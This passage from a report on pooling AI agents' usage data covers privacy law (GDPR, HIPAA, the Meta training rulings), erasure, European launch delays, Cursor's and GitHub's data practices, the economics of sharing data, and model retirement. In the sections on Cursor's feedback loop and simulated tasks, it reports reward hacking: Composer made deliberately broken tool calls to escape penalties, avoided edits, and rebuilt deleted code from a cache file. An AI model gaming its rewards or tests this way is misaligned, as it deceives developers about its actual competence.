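While the agent drafts letters for the hospital, the provider needs no legal basis of its own. The hospital has one because it is treating patients, and the provider follows its instructions. Once the provider decides to use the records to improve its product elsewhere, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller. It then needs its own legal basis, probably legitimate interest, and an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing health data. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions, so the provider would realistically need each patient's explicit consent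 or a research exception grounded in EU or national law. The hospital also needs a legal basis for releasing the records and must respect medical confidentiality.

How freely a lesson can be shared depends heavily on its form. A sentence telling agents to schedule the test earlier identifies nobody, so the GDPR doesn't restrict its circulation. Extracting that sentence from patients' letters still counts as processing personal data, but the hospital could instruct the provider to do it to improve the hospital's own service, then agree to share the result. An adapter trained on 40,000 discharge letters is riskier, because it might reproduce details about a patient with an unusual illness. Privacy law therefore makes it easier to pool short notes that a person can check than to pool model weights.

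The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers hospitals, insurers and their business associates, the contractors that handle identifiable health records for them.

| | EU hospital (GDPR) | US hospital (HIPAA) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts the hospital's letters | Provider acts as processor | Provider acts as business associate |
| Provider trains a shared product on identifiable records | Provider needs a legal basis and a health-data exception; hospital needs a basis for disclosure | Generally needs each patient's written authorisation |
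| Provider removes identities first | Nobody may be identifiable by any means reasonably likely to be used | Removing 18 listed identifiers is normally enough |
| Patient wants the data erased | Right to erasure, with exceptions | No general right to erasure |

HIPAA makes pooling much easier once records are de-identified. If its contract with the hospital allows it, the provider can de-identify records by removing names, most dates, record numbers and the other listed identifiers, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining data could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA no longer applies to the resulting data, so the provider can train on them without asking patients. The law also lets a contractor combine identifiable records from several hospitals to analyze those hospitals' own operations, such as by comparing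 their quality of care, but it isn't clear that training a commercial agent would qualify.

In the United States, a hospital's contract largely determines whether its records can be pooled. In the EU, the provider may have no lawful way to pool them even if the hospital agrees. From 2029, a separate EU law on health data will let companies apply for permits to train algorithms on health records inside secure facilities, but this will be slower than learning from each week's work.

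### When weights count as personal data

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the records it was trained on. Some regulators doubted that a model could contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't, because their weights hold only statistical relationships.

The EDPB took a different view that December. It accepted that weights aren't records in the ordinary sense, but noted that researchers had extracted personal data from models. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting the personal data of anyone in its training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to every individual, so a model trained on 40,000 patients' records would fail if even one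 patient's data could readily be obtained from it.

Regulators have to judge each model separately. They may look at how the developer filtered its data, how well the model resisted attacks and who can use it. A model open to the public may need stronger protection than one that only a company's own employees can query. A pooled model is therefore at a disadvantage, because sharing it with thousands of customers gives far more people the chance to extract personal data from it.

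Differential privacy, which the EDPB lists among the methods that count in a developer's favour, could offset this disadvantage. It can protect individuals easily while leaving companies' secrets exposed, so contracts may in the long run be a greater obstacle to pooling than the GDPR.

The EDPB also considered models whose developers broke the law when training them. If such a model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should check how the developer obtained that data. A second hospital that buys the improved agent would have to investigate what happened at the first hospital. If the developer has made the model genuinely anonymous, the original breach shouldn't affect the lawfulness of using it. The developer can still face penalties, but its customers could keep using what the model learned.

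### Meta's training on European posts

Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram content was the main European test of legitimate interest. In June 2024 Meta told European users that a new privacy policy would allow this training from June 26 unless they objected. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta then paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU.

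In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training its AI on adults' public posts and users' conversations with the AI. By then it had changed its objection forms and added de-identification and output filters, according to the Irish regulator, the DPC. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on May 23, and Meta started on May 27, 335 days later than it had first planned.

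The judges accepted that developing a conversational assistant was a legitimate interest. They also accepted Meta's evidence that synthetic data wouldn't work as well, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). They counted in Meta's favor that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers and that users could object before the training. People who had posted since June 26, 2024 could expect the training, because Meta had announced it. The ruling also covered sensitive information, such as health data, that users had shared on the networks, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

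Lawyers disagree about how sound this decision is. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, found it convincing. The law professor Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, calls its reasoning fundamentally flawed. She objects that the court relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and gave too much weight to a one-page press release the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. She also reports that the judges reversed the views they had expressed in court. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them from the losing side.

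A second German court seemed more doubtful that the training was lawful. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied for an injunction at the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein a month after training had begun. The court dismissed the application in August 2025 because the matter was no longer urgent. However, *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* (Tar, 2025) reported that court documents described the training as a likely breach of EU privacy law. Meta denies breaking the law. SOMI brought a collective action for damages in February 2026 (MLex, *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design*, 2026). Both 2025 decisions were in urgent proceedings, and an expert interviewed by Computer Weekly expected the legal position to stay uncertain until the EU's top court rules.

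An AI provider couldn't simply copy Meta's defence, because hospital letters and company emails aren't public, and a patient wouldn't expect their discharge letter to be used to train a product for other hospitals. But the Cologne judges suggested that a company may have to explain less to people if training improves the same product that collected their data. That would help a provider that used conversations with its agent to improve that agent.

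### Getting a person back out

Objecting before training is much easier than removing data afterwards. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, told users in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that they had to object by the end of May 2025 to keep their past posts out of the training data. The Decoder reported that Christine Steffen, a lawyer for the German consumer organisation, warned that data were difficult to retrieve once they had gone into the AI.

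Suppose a provider merges a week of work from many hospitals into its shared weights every Friday. In week 40, a patient successfully requests the erasure of a record that the provider used in week 3. To remove the record's influence completely, the provider would have to go back to the week-2 weights and repeat 38 updates without it. A few such requests a month would have the provider retraining almost constantly. If the agents had kept what they learned in notes, the provider could search the notes and delete the relevant lines. If each hospital had its own adapter, the provider would only need to retrain the one for that patient's hospital.

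Providers will probably look for cheaper alternatives to full retraining, such as filters that block a person's details from the model's answers. The EDPB lists output filters and experimental "unlearning" methods among possible safeguards, but it doesn't say that they always amount to erasure. A Munich court faced a similar problem in a copyright case over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the judges recognised that training data is difficult to remove from a model but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. OpenAI planned to appeal. Bird & Bird expects companies to combine filters with licences or retraining of later versions.

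The EDPB confirms that under the GDPR regulators can go further and order a developer to delete the whole model, though they have to consider whether erasing part of the data or retraining would be enough. No European regulator seems to have used this power against a large language model. In 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to give up the posts it had collected over about three months, and Grok stayed on the market.

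The US Federal Trade Commission has used deletion more often. Between 2019 and 2024 it required at least seven companies to delete algorithms or models derived from improperly obtained data:

- Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in 2019
- Everalbum, a photo app, in 2021
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022
- Edmodo, an education platform, in 2023
- Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, in 2023
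- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, in 2023
- Avast, a security software company, in 2024

None of these orders concerned a general-purpose language model, and an order against one would be far more disruptive. If a provider had trained one model on the work of a thousand hospitals, unlawful data from a single hospital could put the whole model at risk. Past experience suggests this is unlikely, but the possibility gives a cautious provider another reason to keep what its models learn from each customer separate.

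### The unfinished reform of the GDPR

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would add an article to the GDPR recognizing AI training as a possible legitimate interest. The member states' draft of April 15, 2026 explicitly opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the negotiating position they adopted on October 21 included a version of it.

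None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, after which it still has to negotiate with the member states and the Commission. The camps in Parliament were far apart in October, as Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described. (Rudl says that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, while noyb lists Germany among its supporters.)

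How much the new article would change depends on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against other people's. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the company's interest would automatically prevail, even for data that people entered decades ago or for people who have never used an AI company's services. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) argues that companies would still have to weigh these interests, because the article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, and that people would keep their right to object.

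The hospital and its provider would gain less than these headlines suggest. The member states' text would allow health data in training data only as an incidental residue, so deliberately collecting discharge letters wouldn't qualify. A developer that found such data would have to delete them. If that proved technically impossible, the data could stay in the model's weights, but the developer would have to keep them from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

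Under another change, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but someone holds the key, would not count as personal data for a recipient that couldn't identify anyone. A hospital might then send coded records to an independent AI developer that could treat them as anonymous. Cornelißen notes, however, that a company processing data on someone else's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. Agent providers usually process data this way, so they would probably need a separate arrangement to treat the coded records as anonymous. The reform also wouldn't override a customer's contract. It would affect pooling mainly by reducing the legal risk of using ordinary personal data, such as names in emails and support tickets, once the customer had agreed.

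### How late AI products reached Europe

Companies have often launched AI products later in the EU than in the United States, and people tend to blame privacy law for all of these delays. The next table compares late arrivals with same-day launches, using the dates when companies announced or began each release. A dash in the days column means the company excluded the EU at launch without giving a date.

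| Type | Product | US launch | EU launch | Days | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| App | Google Bard | Mar 21, 2023 | Jul 13, 2023 | 114 | Privacy regulator's questions |
| App | Claude | Jul 11, 2023 | May 14, 2024 | 308 | None given |
| App | Meta AI | Sep 27, 2023 | Mar 20, 2025 | 540 | Privacy regulators and training data |
| App | Sora | Dec 9, 2024 | Feb 28, 2025 | 81 | Compliance, no law named |
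| Feature | ChatGPT Advanced Voice | Sep 24, 2024 | Oct 22, 2024 | 28 | No law named |
| Feature | Apple Intelligence on iPhone | Oct 28, 2024 | Mar 31, 2025 | 154 | Competition law |
| Feature | Apple Intelligence on Mac | Oct 28, 2024 | Oct 28, 2024 | 0 | |
| Feature | ChatGPT deep research | Feb 2, 2025 | Feb 5, 2025 | 3 | None given |
| Feature | AirPods live translation | Sep 15, 2025 | Dec 12, 2025 | 88 | Competition law |
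| Memory | Gemini personalisation from search history | Mar 13, 2025 | Excluded | – | None given |
| Memory | ChatGPT memory of all past chats | Apr 10, 2025 | May 8, 2025 | 28 | None given |
| Memory | Gemini Personal Intelligence | Jan 14, 2026 | Excluded | – | None given |
| Model | GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | Mar 14, 2023 | 0 | |
| Model | GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | May 13, 2024 | 0 | |
| Model | Llama 3.2 vision models | Sep 25, 2024 | Excluded by licence | – | Uncertainty about the GDPR |
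| Model | GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 | 0 | |
| Model | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 | 0 | |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 5, 2026 | 0 | |

Privacy law clearly played a part in Bard's delay. In June 2023 the Irish regulator said Google had planned to launch that week but hadn't supplied a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for some kinds of processing. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later. Yet Britain, which had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, got Bard on the same day as the United States and got Claude on the day it launched. How regulators apply the rules, and how much a company fears them, can evidently matter as much as the wording.

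Apple's delays had a different cause. The company blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open some functions to rivals. Apple said complying could compromise users' privacy and security. The Act applied to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and European Mac users could turn on Apple Intelligence, in US English, on launch day. The GDPR applied equally to both devices, so it can't explain why Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones 154 days after it reached Macs.

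Competition law can also restrict pooling directly. The Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across certain services without consent. The consumer organisation in the Cologne case argued that Meta would break this rule by training on Facebook and Instagram posts together, but the court rejected that argument too.

A company's stated reason may also be part of a negotiation. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's decision as a sign that the company knew it was restricting competition. Meta said in 2024 that it would not launch Meta AI in Europe yet because the assistant would be second-rate without local data. It launched the assistant there in March 2025, 68 days before it began training on European posts. Meta could evidently launch without that data, although regulators' questions might still have made it cautious.

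Meta AI also shows how a region can receive improvements without contributing to them. Meta began training on Europeans' posts eleven months later than planned, but it continued to build models from other data in the meantime. Europeans could use the resulting assistant before their posts were used to train it.

### Memory features and new models

Memory and personalisation features seem to reach Europe later than new models. Five of the six models in the table arrived in Europe on the same day as elsewhere, while all three memory features arrived late or were unavailable there at first. OpenAI also excluded Europe and South Korea when it gave paying users an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory in April 2024. In January 2026 it left the EU out of the first release of ChatGPT Health, which can draw on users' medical records.

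This pattern makes sense legally, because a new model can enter an app that regulators have already examined and use the same data in much the same way, while a memory feature stores more about each person and uses old conversations for a new purpose. When ChatGPT's memory of past chats reached Europe, OpenAI left it off by default. Even after launch, then, it would have learned nothing from many users' chats.

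The evidence is still thin because the table covers prominent consumer launches, and three memory features are too few for a reliable average. Companies can also withhold models, as Meta did with Llama 3.2. Business customers had other routes too; Anthropic, for example, opened its API to European developers before it offered them the Claude app. A feature that remembers one person's chats doesn't pool what it learns across users, so a 28-day delay might understate the resistance to a feature that does. Meta's 335-day wait to train on Europeans' posts is probably a better guide to how long pooled learning would be delayed.

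Even a long European delay wouldn't necessarily prevent a sudden improvement across the fleet. If the EU accounts for a fifth of a provider's work, an upgrade withheld there can still reach 80% of the fleet within thirty days. That exceeds the 50% threshold for "simultaneous" improvement, though it would fall short of a stricter 90% threshold.

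## Whether the value of usage data will override customers' refusals

Contracts and privacy law keep a customer's work out of a shared data pool only while customers keep refusing to share it and providers keep accepting that. Both might change if real use became the main way to improve an agent. A provider would then lose a lot by not using data from its most valuable customers, who might also lose a lot by continuing to refuse.

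### The data flywheel

A data flywheel is a cycle in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. The cycle speeds up only if each turn adds more use than the one before. Suppose that 1% more data cuts an agent's errors by 0.2%, as on the learning curve assumed earlier, and that each 1% cut in errors attracts x% more use. A 1% rise in use then leads to a further rise of 0.2x%. Growth continues indefinitely only if x is at least 5. If x is 2, an initial 10% rise in use grows to about 17% and stops there.

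Customers who refuse to share data slow this cycle only if new customers are more likely to refuse than existing ones. If half of each group refuses, the provider has less data, but 1% more use still brings 1% more data. New customers could well refuse more often as a provider moves from hobbyists to banks.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The clearest public example of such a cycle comes from Cursor, the coding company. Jackson and colleagues describe how it updates its Composer model from users' reactions:

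1. Cursor puts a checkpoint, a saved version of Composer, into service behind Auto, the setting that picks a model for the user.
2. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and updates them.
5. It runs the new version through a set of tests and, if nothing has become significantly worse, deploys it.

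The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the model in training is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to keep reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps. The reward signal is also noisy, so the company needs large batches to make progress. A firm with fifty programmers probably couldn't run this loop on its own data.

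Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced them, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement from them.

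The loop also rewarded some bad habits. Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and adjusted the reward. A bad habit that the tests miss can spread to users as quickly as an improvement.

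Five-hour updates suit short tasks such as Composer's suggested edits, which users currently respond to within an hour. But Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background and get feedback from users less often. That feedback would be more informative, because people would be judging a finished result. But if an agent worked for a week before anyone checked it, the feedback would be about a version that Cursor had since replaced many times.

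### Who stays out of Cursor's training data

Cursor's Privacy Mode keeps a user's code out of the learning loop. According to the company's *Privacy and data*, the setting is on by default for all members of a team, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. Individuals on free and Pro plans can switch it on. A question on Cursor's forum, *What are the default privacy settings for different plans?*, mentions that the free plan was set to share data, though this is only one user's observation. In May 2025, Willison (2025) reported Cursor's figure that half its users had Privacy Mode on.

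If Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store a user's prompts, code and editor actions and train its models on them, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. People with Privacy Mode on can still use models trained on other users' data. One of these is Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceX's AI unit. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. The companies designed the model for finance and legal work as well as programming, so data from a code editor has already been used to train a general-purpose product.

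SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 for a reported $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). By the end of November, the product had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). A customer that lets a small company train on its data may therefore find a much larger one training on it a year later. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry before the purchase closed. The inquiry doesn't show that confidential data reached SpaceX, but it would probably make a cautious customer less willing to share.

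Sharing also exposes data to theft. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, explains that an attacker obtained a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside supplier, and copied records of coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few records still contained passwords or keys. The attacker used them to get into Cursor's internal tools and later planted a malicious extension, which up to 5,000 users may have downloaded. The stolen session records affected fewer than 0.05% of users without Privacy Mode, and the attacker got no prompts or code from those who had it on. The incident still gave security departments a concrete reason to keep Privacy Mode on.

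### GitHub Copilot's 2026 policy

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, drew a similar line between individuals and businesses. In March 2026, it announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that it would train on the interactions of people using the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its Copilot coding assistant from April 24 unless they opted out. The change did not apply to Copilot Business or Enterprise. Heise's *Only with opt-out* adds that students and teachers with free Pro accounts were exempt.

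The data include the suggestions a person accepts or changes, the code around the cursor, file names and how the person moves through a project. GitHub doesn't train on private code in storage, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is using Copilot. It can share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model developers. GitHub kept existing opt-outs in place.

Before the change, GitHub had spent about a year adding interactions from Microsoft's own employees to its training data. GitHub reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates for suggestions in several languages, but gives no figures. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and later delete it. Cursor's count of edits that remain in the code is more convincing.

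Employers can close the gap that personal plans leave. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use a personal Copilot plan on university code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, collects detailed code data by default only from individuals with a free non-commercial licence. Staff at a company can't share such data until an administrator allows it. In all three cases the vendor has excluded organisations by default and sought data from individuals instead.

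### Patel's case that customers will give in

In August 2026 Patel argued that this restraint won't last, because learning from use widens a leader's advantage. The best model attracts the hardest and most useful work, along with plenty of feedback, which improves it further. Continual learning would also make delaying a release a bigger disadvantage. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before its public release in June 2026, and a rival with a continually learning model could have spent those months gathering experience.

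*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes "across-user" learning, in which a firm combines its customers' data to improve the product for all of them, from "within-user" learning, in which the product improves for one customer as that customer keeps using it. Across-user learning corresponds to pooling, and within-user learning to an agent that learns inside one tenant. In the paper's model, the size of the market leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve, the data each firm starts with and what customers expect. Once more data barely improves the product, data does little to protect the leader, because a rival needs only enough to reach the same plateau.

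Web search is the closest commercial precedent, because search engines have learned from users' clicks for decades. Schaefer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, found that Yahoo's results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied search engines that began deleting old logs sooner after pressure from policymakers, and found little evidence that accuracy suffered. Both findings can be true if recent clicks are enough for common queries and old ones add little. Klein and colleagues, who worked with the small search engine Cliqz, found that the gap in quality between Cliqz and Google came mainly from less popular queries.

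Agents' work probably has more rare cases than web search does, because a long task can go wrong in many ways. A leader's advantage might therefore last longer. But data from one kind of work doesn't always help with another. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with a longer history of that product, but that data on more products generally made no difference. A customer whose agents face a similar problem would gain more from its own records than from anyone else's.

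Patel next predicts that providers will subsidise customers who share their data, much as Google gives away search. Small versions of this already exist, such as JetBrains's free licence and Google's free Gemini API, where prompts can be used for training, unlike those of paying customers. In 2025 OpenAI gave some developers free daily use of its models if they shared their API traffic. These offers mostly appeal to people and small firms with little money. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI would need a far larger discount before it asked its lawyers to reconsider.

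He also thinks providers may withhold their best models from businesses that refuse. GitHub, however, has so far promised people who opt out that they will keep every feature. The nearest precedent for withholding models is the 2026 retention dispute, in which Anthropic gave way within three months. Such a threat works only if the other leading providers make the same demand or have much worse models.

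Finally, Patel expects customers to accept lock-in. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code with almost no difficulty. Once an agent has spent months learning how a company works, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. Companies will anticipate this, he writes, but the alternative may be an agent that never improves.

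Lock-in, however, comes from what an agent learns about one customer, which a provider can keep in that customer's own adapter or notes, so it doesn't lead directly to pooling. A bank could depend completely on a well-trained private agent and still forbid the provider to share anything the agent had learned.

The provider could sell learning agents only to customers who share their usage data, but a rival could then win business by selling the same agent without that condition. It might work better to offer private learning for two years, let customers come to rely on it, and ask for training rights when their contracts come up for renewal. A customer that refused would have to give up its trained agent, unless it had kept the notes and adapters in a form that another model could use. This is probably the most plausible way for customers to stop refusing, but it would take years to reach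 most large customers because their contracts end at different times.

### What one customer's refusal costs

Even customers who want a better shared model have a reason not to contribute. Suppose a thousand firms pool their data, and each still loses $10 million a year to its agents' mistakes. On the curve assumed earlier, one firm's withdrawal would raise everyone's errors by about 0.02%, costing that firm another $2,000 or so a year. If sharing costs it $50,000 in legal work and risk, it is better off withdrawing and continuing to use the shared model. Its withdrawal would cost the thousand firms about $2 million a year in total. If every firm withdraws for the same reason, the pool disappears and each firm's annual losses rise to about $40 million.

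Economists call this a free-rider problem. A provider can solve it with a payment, because the provider gains when all its customers' agents improve. In the example, a provider that captured a tenth of the $2 million, or $200,000, could pay the firm $100,000 to stay and keep the rest. This is a better argument for Patel's subsidies than the comparison with Google.

The payment would be much larger for early contributors. With only ten firms in the pool, an eleventh would save the same thousand users about $470 million a year. A provider would offer far more for the first few firms in a field than for the last few hundred. If data from other fields doesn't help with hospital work, the first few hospitals to share could get very good terms, even from a provider with plenty of data from software companies.

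No sensible payment would be enough for a firm that expects to lose more from sharing its data than the data is worth to everyone else. A manufacturer that stood to lose $5 million in sales to better-informed rivals would turn down anything up to the $2 million in the example. Such losses might be large because, Brown suggests, a company's most valuable documents may be its authoritative ones, which set out an approved method, its exceptions and the lessons behind it. An agent would learn a great deal from them, and so would a competitor that used the same agent. IBM had a similar concern in 2012, when it restricted its employees' use of Siri because Apple might receive sensitive information and use it to improve the service.

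Refusing can also become pointless. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) shows that when one person's data reveals something about others, the price of data falls, because people have less reason to guard what a buyer can already infer. Suppose a shared model has already learned to recognise the early signs of a failing machine from the data of three of the manufacturer's rivals. The manufacturer then protects little by withholding its own data, and may as well take the discount. Firms in an industry could therefore refuse for years, then agree quickly after a few had shared.

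### Rivals who sell privacy

A provider with less data has the most to gain from customers who refuse to share, because it can attract them by promising isolation even if it can't offer the best model. OpenAI's offer during the retention dispute put this kind of pressure on Anthropic, and coding tools also compete on privacy settings. Open-weight models further limit what a provider can demand.

This protection weakens as the gap in quality grows. On the assumed curve, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data would make about 58% more errors. A law firm might accept that for confidential mergers but not for ordinary correspondence, so it could send the mergers to the rival and the correspondence to the leader. The leader would then receive routine work, which it can get from any customer, but not the specialised work it wanted.

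Providers can also sell privacy as a premium feature, as Google does with its paid API and GitHub does with its business plans. If this pattern continues, providers will make their profits from customers who refuse to share data and collect data from those who pay little or nothing. They would then have less reason to pressure the customers who refuse, particularly if they can get similar data elsewhere.

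### Simulated tasks and employees' work

Cursor relies heavily on tasks it creates for itself. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra training on code, followed by reinforcement learning in copies of the environment that users see. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the company's own benchmark, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, and 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, up from 47.9%. These scores don't measure the same thing as the A/B test of user feedback, and the new model had other advantages, including more training on code. But the main improvement between versions evidently didn't depend on the five-hour loop.

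Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. To make one kind of task, an agent takes a working program with many automatic tests and deletes one feature while keeping the rest intact. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it succeeded, without any customer taking part. For Grok 4.5, Cursor had large groups of agents build the practice environments, including some that would have required months of work from hundreds of engineers.

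Simulation has its own problems. In one task, Composer 2.5 reconstructed part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Synthetic tasks can teach a model to make a program pass its tests, but they provide less information about whether an engineer will like the result. Few jobs outside programming have automatic tests.

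An AI developer's own employees can supply some of the missing human reactions. Cursor drew its benchmark from its engineers' coding sessions, and GitHub planned to add its employees' interactions to those of Microsoft employees. Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees, who do legal, financial and sales work as well as programming. A company this large could test continual learning on a wide range of office jobs before asking any customer for permission. It couldn't learn much about surgery or mining that way. It would still need to pay experts in those fields, whose examples cost far more than recordings of work people would have done anyway.

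### Buying a bankrupt airline's records

AI companies can also buy the records of businesses that no longer need them. Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, shut down in May 2026. Bomey (2026) reported in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* that Google won a bankruptcy auction in August for much of Spirit's internal data with a bid of $10 million. The data include about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, spreadsheets, audits, presentations and project plans, but no passenger profiles. Google paid less than two cents per message, even if the other documents were worth nothing. Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, made the next-highest bid, $7.5 million.

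A bankrupt company no longer has a business to protect from competitors, which removes its strongest commercial reason for refusing to share data, and its creditors want money. Its former employees still have an interest in their own messages, and at Spirit Airlines they won concessions. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the flight attendants' union sued and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug tests, disciplinary records and identity documents, and to let an independent assessor check that the rest no longer identified anyone. The union dropped its objection on November 9, and the judge approved the sale on November 17.

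Old records can only partly replace experience from deployed agents. They show how airline staff dealt with a cancelled flight or a late supplier, which could help an agent in many other companies, and purchases like this could make a new base model better at office work in general. But the records don't show what an agent would have done, or how a manager would have corrected it. Buying them is also slower than getting continuous feedback from customers. Google had to wait three months after the auction for approval, whereas Cursor can act on a user's correction the same day.

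## Fixed model versions, retirement dates and staged releases

After a new model becomes available in a customer's region, someone still has to decide when to switch to it. In a chat app, the provider makes that decision for most people by changing the default. A company that has built its own software on a model can choose when to switch, but only until the provider retires the old version.

### Snapshots and aliases

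Every request a program sends to an AI provider includes the name of a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that usually has a date in its name. For example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 is GPT-5 as OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025. Staying on one snapshot is called version pinning.

Other model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. According to its release notes, Google switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, so programs using that alias changed models with no change to their code. Google emails customers two weeks before such a switch.

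Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is still a fixed snapshot like the dated ones, although many people believe it follows the newest release. An alias, however, can give two customers different models on the same day. The attorney Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, notes that Anthropic's "best" alias meant Fable 5 for organisations that could use it and an Opus model for those with zero data retention.

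### How long a snapshot lasts

The table compares three AI developers' terms in late 2026 with those of Amazon Bedrock, a reseller run by Amazon's cloud company, AWS.

| Service | Guaranteed life | Minimum notice | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | None stated | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic API | 1 year for recent models | 60 days | Requests fail |
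| Gemini API | None stated for stable models | 2 weeks for previews; varies for stable models | Google often sends requests to a newer model |
| Amazon Bedrock (models launched since September 7, 2026) | Varies by model | 6 months or 45 days | Requests fail |

The one-year figure comes from the earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models get the six-month notice, but OpenAI's terms apply to GPT-6.1 Sol even on Amazon's service.

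OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it told developers that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, though both appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Google gives its developers much less time. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, 56 days later. Its release notes gave no earlier warning. In September, Google told customers it would keep serving the older Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave that notice 45 days later and began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects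 Google's announcements. The two models accept somewhat different instructions, so the switch could break a program as well as upgrade it.

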